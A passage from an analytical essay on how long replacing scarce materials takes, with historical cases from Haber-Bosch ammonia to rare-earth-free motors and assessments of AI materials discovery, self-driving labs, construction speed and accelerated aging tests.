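The German chemist Fritz Haber combined nitrogen directly with hydrogen to make ammonia. The reaction is very slow at low temperatures, but at high temperatures the ammonia breaks down again. Haber's early experiments, at 1,000°C and ordinary pressure, yielded only 0.005 percent ammonia. High pressure favors ammonia because the reaction turns four volumes of gas into two. After a rival, Walther Nernst, disputed his results, Haber repeated the experiments under pressure and calculated that 200 atmospheres and 600°C would yield about 8 percent. His assistant Robert Le Rossignol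 built a steel apparatus that could withstand these conditions. In July 1909, they showed chemists from the company BASF that it could produce liquid ammonia continuously.

Haber's best catalyst was osmium, an extremely rare metal. BASF bought about 100 grams, probably most of the world's supply, and began looking for a replacement. Its chemists ran more than 2,000 tests on 24 identical machines and found that iron with small additions worked well. Meanwhile the steel tubes kept bursting, because hydrogen seeped into the hot steel and removed its carbon. The engineer Carl Bosch solved this in February 1911 with a soft iron lining and small holes in the outer wall that let the hydrogen escape. Tests that March persuaded BASF to order a full-size unit, and its plant at Oppau began operating in September 1913.

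Research took about twelve and a half of the fifteen years after Crookes's warning, and construction took the other two and a half. Chemists had developed synthetic rubber years before the shortage, so construction accounted for most of that delay, and faster research in 1942 would have saved little time.

Ammonia synthesis took less work than the fifteen years suggest. Haber began studying it only in 1904 and at first thought electric arcs more promising. The French chemist Henri Le Châtelier had patented a high-pressure process in 1901, but gave up when his apparatus exploded. BASF's *1913 / First Ammonia Synthesis Plant* dates the company's work on the industrial process from 1908, so the work took a determined company about five years. Better judgment about which method to pursue might have saved more time than faster experiments.

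The first plant was also small. It could make 20 tons of ammonia a day, or about 6,000 tons of fixed nitrogen a year, while the world's cyanamide plants fixed about 28,000 tons in 1914.

### Where the years went in other cases

The table shows how many years each of four steps took in each case. Question marks indicate rough estimates or unknown times. The steps don't always add up to the whole period because some overlapped, and because companies and governments also spent time deciding whether to act.

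| Case and period | Research | Qualification | Building and retooling | Stock turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ammonia from air, 1898–1913 | 12.5 | 0? | 2.5 | 0 |
| Treated railroad ties, 1910–1930s | 0 | 0? | 18? | 8 |
| Synthetic quartz, 1941–1971 | 15 | ? | 15? | 0? |
| Synthetic rubber, 1942–1944 | 0 | 0? | 2.4 | 0 |
| Silver magnet coils, 1942–1943 | 0 | 0? | 1.3 | 0 |
| Ferrite loudspeaker magnets, 1978–1980 | 0 | Under 1? | 2? | 0 |
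| Neodymium magnets, 1978–1986 | 6? | ? | 2? | 0 |
| Nickel capacitors, 1996–2000 | 0 | 0? | 4? | 0 |
| Dysprosium-saving magnets, 2010–2013 | 0 | 0.3 to 5 | 0.5 to 2 | 0 |
| Aluminum car wiring at BMW, 2011–2025 | ? | 14? with retooling | See left | 0 |
| Cobalt-free car batteries, 2016–2025 | Up to 3? | 1? | 9? | 0 |
| Tesla's motor without rare earths, 2023–2026 | 3.5? for all steps | See left | See left | 0 |
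| New makers of tantalum capacitors, from 2026 (forecast) | 0 | 1 to 2 | 1.5 to 2 | 0 |

Stock turnover mattered only for railroad ties, because the untreated ones already in the track kept rotting.

Research usually took either most of the time or almost none, so the 40 percent in the earlier example is not typical. It took no time in the quicker cases, such as rubber, silver and dysprosium. When research had to start after the shortage began, the result usually came too late. For example, researchers first reported neodymium magnets, which contain no cobalt, in 1984, after the 1978 cobalt shortage had ended. Faster research would therefore help most in these late-starting cases, which histories of successful substitution tend to leave out.

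### How long do new materials take?

*AI4X Roadmap* (2025), a survey of AI in science, estimates that a new material typically takes 10 to 20 years to get from the laboratory to a commercial product. The National Academies quote a government paper that gives the lithium-ion battery as an example. Researchers conceived of it in the mid-1970s, but it came into wide use only in the late 1990s.

These figures are less reliable than they look. The US government's Materials Genome Initiative aims to develop and deploy materials at least twice as fast, but *Quantitative Benchmark for Time to Market (QBTM) for New Materials Innovation* (2016), from the US standards agency NIST, points out that there had been no consistent way of measuring how long this takes. Some materials have been much faster. A lead-free solder invented in 1994 became the world standard for electronics by 2006, and neodymium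 magnets took only two years to go from publication to production. Both met a need that manufacturers already had, whereas some slower materials weren't adopted until someone invented a product that used them.

The American company QuesTek has tried to shorten the process by designing steels on a computer. NIST's *Materials Innovation Case Study* follows one of these steels, Ferrium M54, from the first proposal in January 2007 to the end of 2015. The Navy used M54 for the arm of the tail hook that stops a training jet on an aircraft carrier.

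| Stage | Months | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 8 | Computer models and a private database helped choose the composition |
| Development | 28 | QuesTek tested small melts, then a batch of 1,500 pounds |
| Manufacturing | 54 | A steelmaker produced 12-ton batches, and other firms made the first three hook arms |
| Deployment | 16 | The Navy ordered 40 more and flew the first |

If the design stage had taken no time, the project would have been only 8 percent shorter. Removing both design and development would have shortened it by 34 percent, to nearly six years. NIST credits QuesTek's models with speeding up the work, but there was no similar project without them for comparison, so it is impossible to say how much time they saved.

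Computer models helped in later stages too. An aerospace handbook lists the minimum strength that engineers may assume for each metal, and adding a new metal normally requires data from ten production batches. QuesTek used a statistical model to predict the minimum from three batches. The prediction gave the Navy enough confidence to pay for three test parts before the steel was in the handbook. Another model helped the forging company adjust its process.

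Much of the remaining delay came from QuesTek waiting for a slot in another company's production schedule and then looking for money for the next stage. A customer with more money and a more urgent need could have avoided some of that delay. But the machinists also had trouble because they had practiced on softer metal than that used in the finished parts, whose thin walls vibrated during cutting. To avoid this, they would have needed to practice on the real parts or have a very good simulation.

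The steel needed approval, and the Navy also had to test the part made from it. An earlier QuesTek steel, Ferrium S53, first flew thirteen months after it was approved, according to *Computational Materials Design* (Olson, 2011). Later uses can be quicker. Once M54 was proven, the Navy agreed to let it replace another steel in some landing gear of the F/A-18 fighter, generally without testing each part or fully requalifying it, according to the trade site Airframer.

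### From predicted crystal to usable material

News about AI and materials often fails to distinguish between predicted, synthesized, qualified and mass-produced materials. A predicted material exists only in a computer, while a synthesized one exists as a sample, perhaps of a few grams. A qualified material has passed the tests for a particular use. Only a mass-produced material can relieve a shortage, because it is available in the quantities that factories need.

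In 2023 Google DeepMind released 380,000 crystal structures that its GNoME system had predicted to be stable. The chemists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined a random sample and found none that was credible, useful and new, according to 404 Media's *Google Says It Discovered Millions of New Materials With AI*. They also objected to calling the structures materials, because they think a material should have some demonstrated use.

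The same year, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory, had made 41 new compounds out of 58 it attempted. Critics reexamined the X-ray data and concluded that none was new. In most cases, the predicted crystal had each element in its own place, but two elements had probably mixed at random in the real sample, making it a known compound. In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues acknowledged these concerns, lowered the count to 36 of 57, and explained that "new" had meant new to their prediction system. A-Lab still showed that robots could carry out the experiments with little help, but it was poor evidence that they were finding new materials.

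*Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions* (Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more careful test. The team chose 34 compounds that public databases listed as stable or nearly so, and tried to make each by melting its elements together with an electric arc. Only three were entirely new and formed in a predicted structure. Ten formed with their elements mixed at random, and many others separated into known compounds. All three successes contain platinum, so they are unlikely to help with a shortage of anything else.

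Some of those 31 predictions may still have been right, because another method might have produced the compounds. Predictions work much better in some areas of chemistry than in others. Di Gianluca and colleagues cite an earlier group that made 15 of 16 predicted compounds in one well-understood family, and another that made none of its 15 candidates among sulfides and selenides. Better filters should help. One existing model estimates from the composition alone how likely the elements are to mix. It gave the three new compounds about a 20 percent chance of mixing, and it gave most of the ten that did mix a chance of more than 50 percent.

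Checking whether a compound is new is also difficult. Microsoft's MatterGen, an AI system that generates crystal structures, proposed a compound that researchers then made, but chemists had already made it in 1971. Prein, O'Leary and colleagues (2025), in *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery*, used a model that scores how easily a compound can be made. They made 7 of their 16 targets in three days, although six of the seven had already appeared in the literature. This matters less to someone trying to replace a scarce metal, because a forgotten compound could be just as useful as a new one.

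Work on magnets has produced similarly early results. In 2024 the British company Materials Nexus announced that AI had helped it design, make and test a rare-earth-free magnet in three months. In 2025 researchers at the University of New Hampshire used AI to extract data from scientific papers and build a database of about 67,000 magnetic compounds, including 25 that nobody had recognized as staying magnetic at high temperatures. A motor magnet also has to resist demagnetization, which depends on the size and arrangement of its grains as well as on the compound. Neither result shows that a factory could make a magnet good enough for a car motor.

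### Can laboratories keep up?

*Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that computers can predict materials orders of magnitude faster than chemists can make them, and concludes that synthesis and measurement now limit discovery. Smit and Garcia (2026) write in *The data-only illusion in materials discovery* that materials science has too little data for AI to succeed without a good understanding of chemistry.

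More laboratories could close much of this gap. Prein and colleagues tested 16 compounds in three days, or almost 2,000 a year. Each of the main databases lists around 100,000 compounds as stable. One such laboratory would need about fifty years to try them all, but a hundred could do it in six months. The laboratories would probably have to try more than one recipe for each compound, and most compounds would be useless.

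Chemists can also test many compositions at once. *AI-enhanced discovery and accelerated synthesis of metal phosphosulfides* (Sanz Rodrigo and Kryger-Nelson, 2026) describes thin films that each contain more than 100 compositions, varying from one end to the other. Four experiments yielded four compounds that had no existing recipes. Thin films suit solar cells and chips better than magnets or steel beams, which would need a separate manufacturing process.

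In a self-driving laboratory, software uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one, and robots carry it out. *AI4X Roadmap* reports that this has cut some experimental cycles from months to days. Until recently, though, engineers had to reprogram such a laboratory for each new kind of experiment.

In *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), AI agents did this work. From photographs and equipment manuals, the agents built a simulation of the laboratory, wrote the control programs and practiced the robot's movements. They then tested and corrected the movements on the real robot. A person approved the plan before the system prepared 96 tiny samples of cadmium sulfide crystals from 48 recipes. A robot arm carried the samples to a sealing machine and then to an instrument that measured how brightly they glowed. The samples stayed there at 60°C for eight hours because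 the crystals took that long to grow.

This is strong evidence that AI can shorten the time it takes to set up experiments. It also weakens one criticism of current AI agents. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argued in May that they have no way to use physical results to correct their models. Bai's system did use them to correct its simulation of the laboratory, though not the theories that predict which materials are stable. The article's other main point still holds. In research on solid battery electrolytes, one of the most active areas, few AI-predicted materials have reached experimental tests at any scale.

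### Could superintelligence speed up the physical steps too?

All of this evidence comes from AI well short of superintelligence. Someone who expects rapid substitution could accept the delay formula and still argue that superintelligence would shrink every term in it. Better simulations would reduce the number of tests, thousands of trials could run at once, and robots would build the factories. AI could also avoid the need for new materials by designing products around materials engineers already trust.

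Each of these has happened on a small scale. QuesTek replaced seven batches of steel with a model calculation, at least for an early decision. BASF used 24 machines to run 2,000 catalyst tests in about 84 rounds. With 2,000 machines it could have run every test in a single round, but the chemists couldn't have learned from early results. Designing around trusted materials may be the most powerful of the four, because it can remove most of the research and much of the qualification. The designers of ferrite motors and aluminum power lines did this.

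There is also historical evidence that construction can keep up with a boom. When war cut Germany off from Chilean nitrate in 1914, the government paid for new fertilizer and explosives plants. Travis reports that cyanamide production grew more than twentyfold by the end of the war. Human workers in a country under blockade thus doubled production about once a year for four years. They already knew the process, started from a small base, and had absolute priority, so few peacetime industries could do the same.

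Most factories take one to two years to build. The fastest large industrial plants now take about six months, and Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. Binder, whose estimates of ore and energy limits assume full automation, thinks robots working around the clock could cut construction to between three and six months. If demand doubles every year, it grows 5.7-fold during a two-and-a-half-year project but only 1.4-fold in six months, so faster construction could make a severe shortage manageable.

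But a finished building still needs machinery. Binder notes that some specialized equipment takes more than a year to arrive, and large power transformers take even longer. Construction robots can't shorten that wait unless other robots are making more transformers, and transformer makers need machinery too.

Binder's model of the transition from today's economy assumes that AI and robots can already do every job, and calculates how fast the United States could redirect production toward machinery, metals and power plants. In the model, energy is the slowest important industry to expand.

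| Assumptions | Time for energy production to double |
|---|---|
| Factories run at current hours, and new equipment works at once | 4.3 years |
| Factories run around the clock, and new equipment works at once | 2.4 years |
| The same, with realistic construction and delivery delays | About 4 years |
| The same, with some of the extra output going to consumers | 4 to 5 years |

The second doubling takes only about two more years, because by then the economy makes much more machinery. Tearing down existing buildings and machines for their parts would save at most a few months. So the first few years are slow, even on optimistic assumptions about labor. If demand for one scarce part doubled every year for the first four years, it would grow 16-fold while energy production only doubled.

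These times could be too long, since the model assumes no new technology and superintelligent engineers would surely find better ways to build. They could also be too short, because the model starts with a mature robot workforce and perfect planning, and because it covers whole industries and could miss a shortage of one small component. The estimates are most useful as evidence that physical expansion would probably take years at first, even with unlimited workers.

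Robots in late 2026 are a long way from that starting point. Bai and colleagues' AI agents taught a robot arm to open the drawer of a laboratory instrument made for people and place a tray inside, which requires accuracy to within a millimeter. At first the AI had to stop and reason about each movement, which was too slow for a real experiment, so it saved the successful movements as fixed programs. The robot worked indoors with known equipment and speed limits, and a person could stop it. A construction site changes every day and involves much heavier loads. Other researchers have begun using general-purpose AI models to control robots, so progress could be fast, but the three-to-six-month construction times assume a workforce that builders do not have yet.

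### Which waits are hardest to shorten?

Waits for funds or a place in a production schedule should be the easiest to shorten, because a buyer can pay for priority. Governments can also speed up approvals if they accept more risk. Some other waits depend on physical or biological processes. Quartz crystals take 30 to 60 days to grow, and guayule shrubs need about four years. Field notes that Thomas Edison, who spent his last years looking for American rubber plants, thought guayule unsuitable for an emergency for this reason. Breeders might develop a faster-growing shrub, but they would have to grow it to test it.

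Tests of how a material ages are probably the hardest to shorten. Engineers usually speed them up with heat. For many kinds of chemical damage, a part ages faster by a factor of

e^[(E/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

where T_use and T_test are the temperatures in normal use and in the test, in kelvins, k is Boltzmann's constant, and E is the energy barrier that the damaging reaction has to overcome. Suppose a part will run at 55°C and engineers test it at 125°C. If E is 0.7 electronvolts, the part ages about 78 times as fast, and a test of 1,000 hours represents nearly nine years of use. If E is really 0.5, the same test represents only two and a half years.

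Superintelligent researchers could probably estimate E better and detect damage earlier with more sensitive instruments. They would still have to know which kind of damage to look for. Heating a material can cause failures that never happen in normal use, and it can fail to produce others that do, like those that appeared later in nickel capacitors and aluminum house wiring.

Testing more samples at once helps engineers detect rare failures, but it may not shorten the wait for failures that take years to develop. If 3,000 parts all survive a month-long test, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that fewer than one in 1,000 will fail in a month of similar use. If cracks take five years to form, however, testing even a million parts for a month might not reveal any. A simulation could predict such cracks only if it included the process that causes them, and the best way to check it would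 be to compare its predictions with parts that had aged for years.

Old equipment could provide some of this evidence. Engineers have decades of experience with aluminum, ferrite and silicon under many conditions, which is another advantage of designs that use known materials. For a new material, manufacturers can age a few parts in the laboratory ahead of those in use. They can also start with products that are easy to inspect and replace, or that don't have to last long. A server that its owner will replace in five years needs much less evidence of durability than a solar panel with a 25-year guarantee or a transformer that a power company expects to run for forty years.
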